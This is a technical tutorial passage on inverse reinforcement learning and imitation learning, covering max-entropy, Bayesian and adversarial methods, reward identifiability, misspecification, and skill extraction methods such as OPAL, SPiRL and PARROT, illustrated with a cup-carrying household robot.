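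L(θ) = θ · f_D − log Z(θ).

The gradient of the first part with respect to θ is f_D. For the second part,

∇ log Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ)) f(τ) / Z(θ) = Σ P(τ) f(τ),

where both sums run over all trajectories. The last expression is the average feature counts of a learner that follows the current model, written f_θ. The gradient is therefore

∇L(θ) = f_D − f_θ.

If the demonstrators deliver more cups than the learner, the reward's weight on deliveries goes up, and if they step on the rug less often, the weight on rug steps goes down. The updates stop when the learner's counts match the demonstrators'.

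We can work through one update for the cup robot, which has three options. The two features are steps on the rug and deliveries. Of ten demonstrators, eight went around the rug and two went across it. Both weights start at zero, so the learner at first takes each option equally often.

| Option | Rug steps | Deliveries | Demonstrators | Learner before | Learner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 2 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 25% |
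| Around the rug | 0 | 1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |
| Stay at the counter | 0 | 0 | 0% | 33% | 31% |

The demonstrators average 0.4 rug steps and 1 delivery, while the learner averages 0.67 of each. The gradient is −0.27 for rug steps and +0.33 for deliveries. With a step size of 1, these become the new weights. Going across the rug now has a return of −0.20, going around it 0.33, and staying put 0. Taking exponentials gives 0.82, 1.40 and 1.00, and dividing each by their total gives the last column.

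After many such updates, the rug weight settles at −0.69, which makes the detour four times as likely as the direct route. If 88% of the demonstrators had taken the detour, the weight would have settled at −1, the penalty in the original example. The weight on deliveries keeps rising because every demonstrator delivered, so a higher weight always fits the demonstrations slightly better. A designer has to eventually stop the updates or penalise large weights.

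The formula needs a correction when actions have uncertain results. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a shortcut that sometimes ends in a state with a low reward. A model that weights whole trajectories by their return gives a high probability to the lucky outcome, as though the agent could choose it, and so it favours risky actions. The corrected method uses *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The learner's policy then comes from three equations:

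Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],
V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),
π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ).

These equations resemble those of Q-learning, with a softened maximum in place of the ordinary one. The gradient is still the demonstrator's average minus the learner's, and the method also works when the reward is a neural network. However, the learner has to solve the equations again after every change to the reward.

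### What Bayesian methods add

The maximum-entropy method returns one set of weights, with no indication of how many others would have fitted about as well. *Bayesian IRL* gives every candidate reward a probability:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) · P(R),

where P(R) is how plausible the reward was beforehand. Suppose the robot only has to choose between the two routes, and we consider two candidates equally plausible: a rug step costs either 1 or nothing. The detour has a probability of 88% under the first and 50% under the second. After one demonstrated detour, the probability that rug steps are costly rises from 50% to 64%, and after three it is about 85%. If nobody ever came near the cat's bed, the learner's uncertainty about stepping on it stays as it was, which is a reason to ask someone before trying it.

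Bayesian IRL takes a lot of computation because the learner has to work out good behaviour for many candidate rewards. According to Gleave and Toyer, as of 2022 researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments, while methods derived from maximum-entropy IRL could handle simulated robots with continuous movements.

### Using a classifier as the reward

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares step 2 of Abbeel and Ng's loop to training a classifier that separates the demonstrator from the policies found so far. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that the classifier classifies as the demonstrator. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL, 2016) does this with neural networks and without hand-made features.

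GAIL trains a classifier D(s, a) to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrations and not from the learner. The learner receives a reward such as log D(s, a), so it earns more for behaviour that looks demonstrated. The two take turns to improve. Given equal amounts of both kinds of data, the best possible classifier is

D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / ( d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a) ),

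where d_E and d_π are how often the pair occurs in the demonstrator's and the learner's behaviour. If the demonstrators turn left at the rug three times as often as the learner, D is 0.75 for that turn, and the learner earns more by turning left. As it turns left more often, D falls towards 0.5.

At equilibrium, the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrators, and the best classifier gives 0.5 to every state and action that occurs, so the reward is the same everywhere. If we used this reward to train a second robot on trips of a fixed length, crossing the rug and going around it would receive the same total reward. Before equilibrium, the classifier scores behaviour relative to one learner, so the reward may not suit another. GAIL is therefore a method for learning a policy, even though it uses a reward during training.

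*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), the method behind Fu, Luo and Levine's transfer experiments, changes the classifier so that a reward can survive training:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) ).

The learner's probability π(a | s) enters the formula separately. When D reaches 0.5, f(s, a) must equal log π(a | s), which is Q(s, a) − V(s) in the maximum-entropy equations, so f still ranks actions after training. This ranking depends on the surroundings during training, since turning left is good only while the table is on the left. To separate out the part that does not depend on them, AIRL can express f as r(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). Then h can account for how promising each state is under the current dynamics, leaving r as the reward, but only under restrictive conditions.

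Adversarial training is also hard to get right. Parr notes GAIL's impressive results compared with earlier methods but warns that adversarial networks are "fiddly".

### Getting the reward from a value function

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no classifier. It rearranges the first of the maximum-entropy equations:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

Since V and the policy can also be computed from Q, learning Q alone gives both the policy and the reward. Suppose Q is 3 for a step, the next state has V = 4, and γ = 0.9. The reward for the step is then 3 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.6. The next state is promising, but the step itself has a negative reward, as a step on the rug would.

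Gleave and Toyer derive the log-probability of the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model. Apart from a constant, it is the demonstrations' average return under r, minus V at the starting state. To train Q, IQ-Learn starts from this result, replaces r with the expression above so that only Q remains to be learned, and adds a penalty on large rewards.

Without the penalty, the method would be behavioural cloning. The V terms from successive steps would combine to leave the discounted sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the demonstrated steps, and Q(s, a) − V(s) equals log π(a | s). With the penalty, the state each action leads to also matters.

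IQ-Learn can train on recordings alone or with extra practice. With continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it usually needs a second network for the policy, because the sum over all actions in V has no simple form. The learned Q also reflects the dynamics of the demonstrations, so a reward extracted from it may not suit a different robot.

### GRACE: rewards written as code

The rewards these neural methods learn are hard for people to check. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write the reward as a short Python program. The model first writes a set of candidate programs from examples in the demonstrations. A version of AIRL's classifier formula then measures how well each program separates demonstrated states from others. The language model revises the better programs using examples they scored wrongly, and the system keeps the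 best. The system can also train an agent on the best program and add that agent's behaviour to the negative examples, which helps expose loopholes in the reward.

In BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms with instructions such as opening a certain door, GRACE used eight demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. Agents trained on GRACE's rewards succeeded more often than GAIL's on 16 of 20 tasks and equally often on the other four. When one reward had to cover many tasks, the success rate was 92% with GRACE and 31% with GAIL, compared with 95% for an agent that received the true reward. GRACE's rewards sometimes led to better results than the true reward, probably because its programs gave partial credit for getting closer to the goal, while the true reward came only at the end. However, an algorithm produced the demonstrations, and the researchers counted only the final state of each as a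 positive example. GRACE therefore had information about which states were successes that an ordinary recording would not include.

The results were more mixed for simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. GRACE, using the open language model Qwen3-Coder, had an average return of 6,085 for a four-legged body, against 5,521 for GAIL and 4,308 for AIRL, both with 200 demonstrations. For a humanoid body, GRACE reached 5,921 and the other two about 6,500. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model worked poorly with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state. Finding each MuJoCo reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

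They also inferred rewards for using a phone's clock app from 28 human demonstrations. The rewards separated positive from negative examples perfectly on held-out data, but the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator, which probably made them easier to distinguish. The reward program for setting a timer gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, more for each correct digit, and 100 for the right time, even if nobody has started the timer. Because the code is readable, a person can see that last rule and change it if they want the timer to run.

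Readable code can still describe the wrong goal. When the task was to open two doors in order, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order. When the task was to sort coloured balls into rooms, it sometimes produced a reward for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. Sapora and colleagues write that adding a relevant failed trajectory easily fixes such errors, but someone first has to notice them or let an agent exploit them.

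### Is the extra reinforcement learning worth it?

Behavioural cloning trains once on a fixed dataset. Abbeel and Ng's method solves a reinforcement learning problem in every round, and ran for 30 rounds in the driving experiment. The maximum-entropy method solves one every time it updates the weights. GAIL and AIRL reduce this computation by improving the policy only a little between changes to the classifier, but the learner still has to practise throughout training. Practice is easy in a game, but slow or dangerous with a real robot unless a good simulator exists.

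The inferred reward gives the learner feedback on its own mistakes without questioning an expert, which DAgger has to do. A robot that drifts towards the wall can try several actions and use the reward to find out which one gets it back to the table. The reward's scores may be unreliable in states that are very different from the demonstrations, so the robot can't recover from every mistake.

Knowing the dynamics can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Abbeel and Ng compared their method with direct copying on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. Their method came close to the expert's performance with a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed. But their method, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, had the advantage of an exact model of the grid. The simplest copying method also moved at random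 in any cell where it had not seen the expert, which a modern cloned network would not do. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether inverse reinforcement learning needs fewer demonstrations than modern cloning, and neither do GRACE's experiments, since they include no cloned policy.

It therefore makes sense to try cloning first when there are many demonstrations and the robot will do the same task in the same place. Inferring a reward makes more sense when there are few demonstrations but the robot can practise easily, or when people need the reward itself, for example to train a different robot.

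## How much of the reward does behaviour determine?

People who want the reward itself need to know how close the inferred reward is to the demonstrator's own. More demonstrations reduce sampling error, but no amount of data can distinguish between rewards that lead to exactly the same behaviour. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it, and partly identifiable if several candidates would remain. Most of the theory makes the generous assumption that the learner has unlimited data and knows exactly how the demonstrator's reward produces their behaviour.

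### Groups of rewards

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function f that turns a reward R into data, such as a policy or the probability of each answer to a comparison. All rewards with the same f(R) form a group. The data identify the group that contains the true reward, but not which member it is.

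Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Let g(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient for this purpose if, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If every reward in the group makes the detour around the rug the best route, any of them is enough to find a policy for the same room, but we still can't tell how much the owner minds a dirty rug.

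### Potential shaping

One change to the reward never affects which policy is best. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and replace the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted sum of the added terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The potential of a terminal state has to be zero, so γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero when the task ends, and it shrinks to zero if the trajectory goes on forever. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which shifts the returns of all trajectories from the same starting state by the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

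Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a start, a middle and a goal, where γ = 0.9 and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Walking straight to the goal has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the three places have potentials of 0, 0.5 and 0, the reward for the first step becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the reward for the second becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The return is still 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. The reward for walking from the middle back to the start is −0.5, so a trip to the middle and back has a return of 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, and the robot can't increase its return by pacing up and down.

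Engineers sometimes add such terms to speed up training. In inverse reinforcement learning they are misleading, because someone reading the shaped reward might conclude that the demonstrator likes the middle of the corridor.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom this leaves when the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model and the reward depends only on the state and action. For any function v of the state, the reward

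r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces the observed policy π, and v is then the value function. No other rewards produce it. A count of the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. The missing 10 are the values of v, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

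Economists faced the same problem when they tried to infer, for example, what workers want from the jobs they accept. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that their standard model of such choices is mathematically the same as the maximum-entropy model. The economists explain varied choices by private influences that the observer cannot see, while the maximum-entropy model assumes the person chooses partly at random. Both explanations predict the same data, so behaviour cannot show which is right. One remedy in economics is to assume that the reward for one action, such as doing nothing, is known in every state. This supplies the 10 missing numbers, but the inferred reward will be wrong if the assumption is wrong.

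### What each kind of data determines

A second ambiguity arises when the result of an action is uncertain. Suppose the robot carries tea over a doorstep, and half the time some of it spills. The owner's reward is −4 for a crossing with a spill and 0 for a clean one. A reversed reward, with −4 for a clean crossing and 0 for a spill, has the same average of −2. The two rewards make crossing the doorstep equally attractive, so the demonstrator behaves the same way under either. Skalse and colleagues call this change *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between the possible next states s′ without changing the average.

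The table lists what Skalse and colleagues prove for unlimited data from one known environment. "Noisy" means the demonstrator or judge follows the noisy-choice model with a known β.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Noisily rational policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
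| Noisy comparisons of clips | Only changes to steps that can never happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from the start | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to steps that nobody can reach |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | Changes of scale and changes to impossible steps; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero |

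The first row assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. A reward of zero everywhere then fits only if they sometimes take every action. Even so, optimal behaviour reveals very little about the size of differences in reward. If the detour carries no penalty, the demonstrator takes it whether the penalty for each step on the rug is 0.001 or 1,000. A noisy demonstrator's choices also reveal the size of the difference if β is known. If β is unknown, the learner can work out only the product of β and the difference.

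For the same reason, noisy comparisons determine more of the reward than perfect ones. A judge's error rate shows how far apart two options are, whereas choices that are always correct show only their order. The order isn't enough when results are uncertain. A robot that knows only that its owner prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and a slow one to a broken cup, can't work out whether to hurry at a 5% risk of breaking the cup. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

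Comparisons of clips can also distinguish the two corridor rewards. One clip shows the robot stepping from the start to the middle, and another shows it standing at the start. The original reward gives both clips 0, so a judge with β = 1 should pick each half the time. The shaped reward gives the first clip 0.45, so the judge should pick it 61% of the time. However, this assumes that people judge a clip only by the reward within it. Someone who picks the first clip because it ends nearer the goal could give the same answers as a judge using the shaped reward.

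### When the surroundings change

All the rewards that fit a noisily rational policy have the same optimal policies in the environment where the learner collected the data, but their optimal policies can differ in another environment. In the doorstep example, if another door offered a route with a reward of −1, demonstrators would mostly use it, because crossing the doorstep has an expected reward of −2. For a steadier robot that spills only 10% of the time, the owner's reward gives crossing an expected reward of −0.4, so the robot should cross. The reversed reward gives crossing an expected reward of −3.6, so a robot following it would use the other door, or spill the tea on purpose if it could tip the cup at will.

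Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the old and new dynamics differ, S′-redistribution can give the actions any average reward in the new environment without changing the behaviour in the old one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore rules out guaranteed transfer, even to very similar dynamics. The proof does rely on rewards that depend on the next state, as the reward for spilling does.

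Rewards that depend only on the state and action can fail too. Suppose the start of the corridor has two openings to the middle, a door and an archway, and the learner has stored the shaped reward as 0.45 for choosing either one. If someone then locks the door, a robot that pushes against it stays in place but still receives 0.45 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.45 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5. Going through the archway to the goal is worth only 0.9, so the robot pushes against the door forever. The 0.45 was correct only for steps that reached the middle. If the learner had stored the reward according to where each step ends, pushing would earn 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the robot would use the archway.

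### Behaviour from several environments

A demonstrator in the house with the locked door would walk through the archway. Under the faulty reward, they would push against the door, so seeing them use the archway rules that reward out. Cao and colleagues show that a learner can recover the reward, up to a constant added everywhere, if it sees noisily rational behaviour for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments.

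*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) helps explain what "sufficiently different" means. Each environment allows its own set of shaping changes. If a change from each set produces the same altered reward, that reward fits the behaviour in both environments and the ambiguity remains.

Cao and colleagues also prove that two discount rates can serve the same purpose as two environments. With γ = 0, a person considers only the immediate reward, so their choices show how the actions in each state compare right now. A more patient person's choices also depend on later rewards, and comparing the two people's choices helps to separate immediate from future reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this case along with two or three experts in different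 environments. The mathematics requires both people to have the same reward, which is easier to arrange with simulated experts than with humans.

Which environments are used can matter more than how many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grid worlds with the same kinds of cell arranged differently. A reward learned in the first works in both, but one learned in the second may fail in the first. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that a reward can transfer without being fully identified if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent.

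If only one environment is available, the learner has to add assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that are sparse, meaning mostly zero, or that have a simple, low-rank structure. In the corridor, sparsity would favour the original reward, which is nonzero on one step, over the shaped one. That would be the wrong choice if the demonstrator actually liked the middle.

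### What if the behavioural model is wrong?

So far we have assumed that the learner knows exactly how reward produces behaviour. Real people don't follow any of the standard models exactly, and the problem becomes harder still if the learner has to infer how a person plans as well as what they want. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the model are harmless under two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

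In the model where people choose actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), with Q as in Q-learning, a learner can assume the wrong β and still pass the stricter test of ranking policies correctly. If it assumes β = 1 for a person whose β is 2, it infers rewards that are twice as large, and doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. No other error passes this test for that model. For the maximum-causal-entropy model, the only error that passes is a wrong weight on entropy.

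The exp(βQ) model tolerates much more by the weaker standard. The inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action some of the time and takes the best ones most often in every state. For example, the person could be careful near the rug and careless elsewhere. A habit that makes the wrong action the most common one would break the guarantee. The model in which people always act optimally tolerates no errors by either standard.

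Neither standard is safe if the learner has the wrong discount rate or the wrong dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. It proves that however small the error in the discount rate or the dynamics, the learned reward can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had thought that a nearly correct value for either would presumably lead to a nearly correct reward.

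In the corridor, a small error in γ can have a large effect. Suppose a person gains 90 on entering the middle, loses 100 on leaving it and gains 1 at the goal, and cannot stop in the middle. With γ = 0.9, walking to the goal is worth 90 + 0.9 × (1 − 100) = 0.9, so the person goes. A learner that uses γ = 0.91 calculates the value as 90 + 0.91 × (1 − 100) = −0.09, so it predicts that someone with this reward would stay at the start. When the person walks to the goal, the learner rejects the true reward.

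This example needs two large rewards that almost cancel, and a designer might have good reason to rule such rewards out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward remains a candidate. Their theorems also concern the worst case, so they don't show how often large errors occur. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites, wrong behavioural models led to large errors, but better models reduced them. Discounting is still a practical concern, because estimates of people's discount rates vary widely and people seem to discount hyperbolically, which no single value of γ can describe.

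Small errors in the observed policy can be just as serious. Suppose one owner dislikes each rug step by 0.01 and another likes it by 0.01. With β = 1, the first takes the detour 50.5% of the time and the second 49.5%. A slight error in measuring these frequencies could reverse the inferred preference, which would count as a distance of 1. The distance would be this large even though the owners hardly care which route the robot takes, because the measure doesn't account for how much they care. The error would matter more if someone used the inferred reward in a setting with many more rugs.

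Skalse and Abate conclude that people should be cautious when using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what someone wants. For imitation, the inferred reward doesn't have to match the demonstrator's intentions as long as it helps the robot reproduce the behaviour.

### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Instead of modelling people's mistakes, a learner can put a limit on how bad the mistakes are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that demonstrator k's expected return is at most εₖ below the best possible. Each demonstrator then has a *feasible reward set*, which contains all the rewards that satisfy

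best possible return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ εₖ.

The learner keeps only the rewards that are in every demonstrator's set. Suppose a delivery earns 10, each step on the rug subtracts an unknown amount c, and the best route avoids the rug. If one demonstrator takes two rug steps and scores at most 3 below the best route, then 2c ≤ 3, so c is at most 1.5. If another takes one rug step and scores at most 1 below the best route, then c is at most 1. The learner therefore keeps only values of c up to 1, even though neither demonstrator acts optimally if c is above zero.

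The central assumption is that the stated limits are correct. If c is really 1 but the learner is given a limit of 0.5 for how far the second person is from the best, it will exclude the true reward. A limit that is too generous will not exclude the true reward, but it is uninformative. For instance, a limit of 5 for the second person would add nothing to what the first person's behaviour had shown.

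Under this assumption, adding demonstrators can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how well the remaining rewards agree with the optimal policy. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has tight limits. The second doesn't require anyone to be close to optimal, but for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator must be nearly at their limit and would have to exceed it under that reward. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

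One test of the method used a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The error was the difference, under the inferred reward, between the best possible return and the return of the truly optimal policy. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error of a maximum-entropy method fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives higher rewards to frequent behaviour and nearly all the demonstrators ignored any given portal.

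In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on examples from up to five simulated demonstrators, who each knew one arithmetic tool and made errors with the others. With all five, the learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing. In both tests, the demonstrators' mistakes came from a simple rule that suited the method. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when they are unknown, but it is unclear whether the guarantees still apply in that case.

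### Acting well under every remaining reward

Even with correct limits, many rewards usually remain. Most algorithms pick one and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose to choose the behaviour that does best in the worst case. If F is the set of remaining rewards and J(π, r) is the expected return of policy π under reward r, the robot should choose the policy that minimises

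max over r in F of [ best possible return under r − J(π, r) ].

Suppose each step on the rug has a penalty between 0 and 1, and the battery power a new robot uses on the detour has a penalty of 0.5. Crossing the rug in two steps could be up to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 worse than the detour. The detour could be at most 0.5 worse than crossing, which happens if the owner doesn't mind the rug steps at all. The detour is therefore the robust choice, and the owner can use its worst-case loss of 0.5 to decide whether to collect more data first.

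Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another, using demonstrations and noiseless comparisons. In their example, a simulated person called Alice assigned values to three objects on a road, and her true preference for one policy over another was 0.39. The rewards consistent with six pieces of feedback gave preferences ranging from −0.62 to 1.02. This range includes zero, so the feedback had not established which policy Alice preferred. The algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a largest possible error of 0.82. Picking a reward arbitrarily from the consistent set could have given an error twice as large.

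The algorithm's worst-case figure covers only the rewards in the set. If a wrong discount rate or an overly strict limit has excluded the true reward, the actual loss can be larger than this figure.

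## How are reusable skills extracted from unlabelled behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is hard to apply to logs and recorded play because the behaviour in them serves many purposes, which are usually unlabelled. Skill extraction instead learns how people or robots tend to act, without inferring their purposes. It represents this behaviour as skills that a learner can reuse when someone later sets a task and supplies a reward.

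### Why skills help

Suppose the cup robot needs 200 steps to fetch a cup and chooses between four actions at each step. There are 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible sequences, and nearly all of them are aimless movement. Now suppose its logs contain 50 ten-step skills, such as reaching, grasping and stepping around a chair. If the robot chooses between these skills instead of single actions, it makes 20 decisions rather than 200, and there are 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, possible sequences. That is still far too many to try one by one, but even when the robot picks a skill at random, it tends to do something sensible.

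In Minecraft, collecting a log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even for a player already facing a tree. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) put the chance that random actions would achieve this at (1/2)⁶⁰, which is less than one in 10¹⁸. If ten attack actions were a single skill, and the agent picked that skill a tenth of the time, it would only need to pick it six times in a row, and the chance would be one in a million.

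### A code for each stretch of behaviour

Most methods don't keep a list of named skills. They learn a code, a short list of numbers z, in which similar stretches of behaviour have similar values. Ajay, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *OPAL*, cut recordings into stretches of ten steps and train three networks on them:

- The *encoder* q(z | τ) takes a whole stretch τ of states and actions and compresses it into a code of eight numbers.
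- The *decoder* π(a | s, z) takes the code and the current state and outputs the next action.
- The *prior* p(z | s₀) takes only the first state of the stretch and predicts which codes are likely.

Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the stretches in the data:

E[ −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, z) ] + β · KL( q(z | τ) ‖ p(z | s₀) ).

The first term is the loss from behavioural cloning, except that the decoder also receives a code z drawn from the encoder's output. It is small when the code holds enough information to reproduce the recorded actions. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes is from the prior's:

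KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log( q(z) / p(z) ),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous codes. Without this term, the encoder could give every stretch an arbitrary code of its own. A learner facing a new task would then have no idea which codes make sense in the current state. The number β sets how much this term counts.

The choice of β determines whether the model uses the code. Suppose half the recorded stretches pass a chair on the left and half on the right, and after the first step the robot's position shows which side it took. Without a code, the decoder gives the first action a probability of 50%, so the first term is log 2 = 0.69. If the code specifies the side, the first term falls to zero. But the prior can't predict the side, so the second term rises from zero to β × log(1/0.5) = 0.69β. With β = 1, the total is 0.69 with or without the code, so the model may well ignore it.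 With β = 0.1, the code reduces the total from 0.69 to 0.07, so the model uses it. Ajay and colleagues therefore recommend giving the second term little weight.

After training, the encoder can turn each ten-step stretch of a log into a single step made up of the starting state, the code, the total reward and the final state. Ajay and colleagues then ran conservative Q-learning on these longer steps to learn which code to choose. Their main tests used recordings of a simulated four-legged "ant" wandering around mazes. The task was to get from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward only at the goal. Using skills instead of single actions raised conservative Q-learning's success rate from 15% to 70% in the larger maze and from 54% to 81% in the medium one.

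The length of the skills seems to account for most of this. When Ajay and colleagues reduced each stretch to one step, the results were similar to those of ordinary conservative Q-learning. Their theory points the same way. It limits how far the learned policy can fall below the recorded behaviour, and the limit contains the factor

1 / ( (1 − γᶜ)(1 − γ) ),

where c is the number of steps in a skill. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 10,000 for single actions and about 1,050 for ten-step skills. Longer skills would reduce it further, but the networks find longer stretches harder to reproduce. Skills were also not the only way to do well. On one of two datasets from a simulated kitchen, an offline method without them, EMAQ, did about as well as OPAL (71% against 69%).

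### SPiRL and PARROT

Pertsch, Lee and Lim proposed a similar model, SPiRL, in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (2020). Its encoder receives only the actions, and its decoder turns the code into a fixed number of actions without using the state. A robot that has started a skill therefore doesn't react to what it sees until the skill ends. Pertsch and colleagues also tried a decoder that receives the state, but later learning became less stable. They suspect this happened because the same code then produced different actions in different states.

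In PARROT, from Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Parrot*, a code stands for one action instead of a stretch. The method learns a function a = f(z; s) that turns random noise z into an action that is likely in state s. Take a gripper that usually moved 5 cm towards a nearby cup in the recordings, give or take 1 cm. The function could then be a = 5 + z, so that values of z between −1 and 1 give movements of 4 to 6 cm. The real function is a neural network, which can also represent several separate groups of likely actions. To train it, Singh and colleagues maximise the probability of the recorded actions,

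p(a | s) = p_z( f⁻¹(a; s) ) · |det ∂f⁻¹/∂a|,

where p_z is the bell curve from which the noise comes, and the last factor corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the noise.

Because f is invertible, every action has a z that produces it. A robot that needs to back 5 cm away from the cup can choose z = −10, a value that random noise would almost never produce. OPAL and SPiRL don't guarantee a code for every movement, so a robot using them may be unable to make some movements.

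| Method | What a code stands for | What the decoder receives besides the code | What keeps later learning near the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPAL | A ten-step stretch | The current state, at every step | Offline learning that is cautious about unrecorded codes |
| SPiRL | A fixed-length sequence of actions | Nothing | A penalty for departing from the skill prior |
| PARROT | One action | The current state | A policy that starts out as random noise, which f turns into likely actions |

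### Keeping later learning close to the prior

SPiRL's skill prior matters most when the robot learns a new task by practising. A high-level policy π(z | s) chooses a skill, the decoder carries it out, and then the policy chooses again. Its objective is to maximise

E[ Σ r̃(s, z) − α · KL( π(z | s) ‖ p(z | s) ) ],

where r̃ is the total reward during a skill and α is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is the special case where p is uniform, and it encourages the robot to try all skills equally. With a learned prior, a robot that holds a kettle mostly tries skills that people used while holding one.

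The best policy for this objective has the same form as advantage-weighted cloning:

π(z | s) ∝ p(z | s) · exp( Q(s, z) / α ).

Suppose the prior assigns a 90% probability to lifting the kettle and 10% to sweeping the counter, but in the new task sweeping is worth 2 more than lifting. The policy sweeps 12% of the time with α = 10, 45% with α = 1 and 86% with α = 0.5. SPiRL adjusts α automatically during training to keep the divergence near a chosen target.

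Pertsch and colleagues also start the policy as a copy of the prior, but this isn't enough by itself. When they trained this copy with the ordinary entropy term, it soon drifted from the prior and learned much more slowly.

Their best-known test used a simulated kitchen and a robot arm with seven joints. The data were 400 recordings in which a person steered the arm remotely through four manipulations, such as sliding a cabinet door. The new task combined four manipulations in a sequence that did not occur in the recordings: open the microwave, move the kettle, turn on a burner and switch on the light. The robot received one reward for each manipulation it completed. With skills and the skill prior, it learned to complete all four. An agent with a prior over single actions completed two, and one with skills but no prior completed only one. In a separate maze task, only the agent with both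 skills and the skill prior reached the goal.

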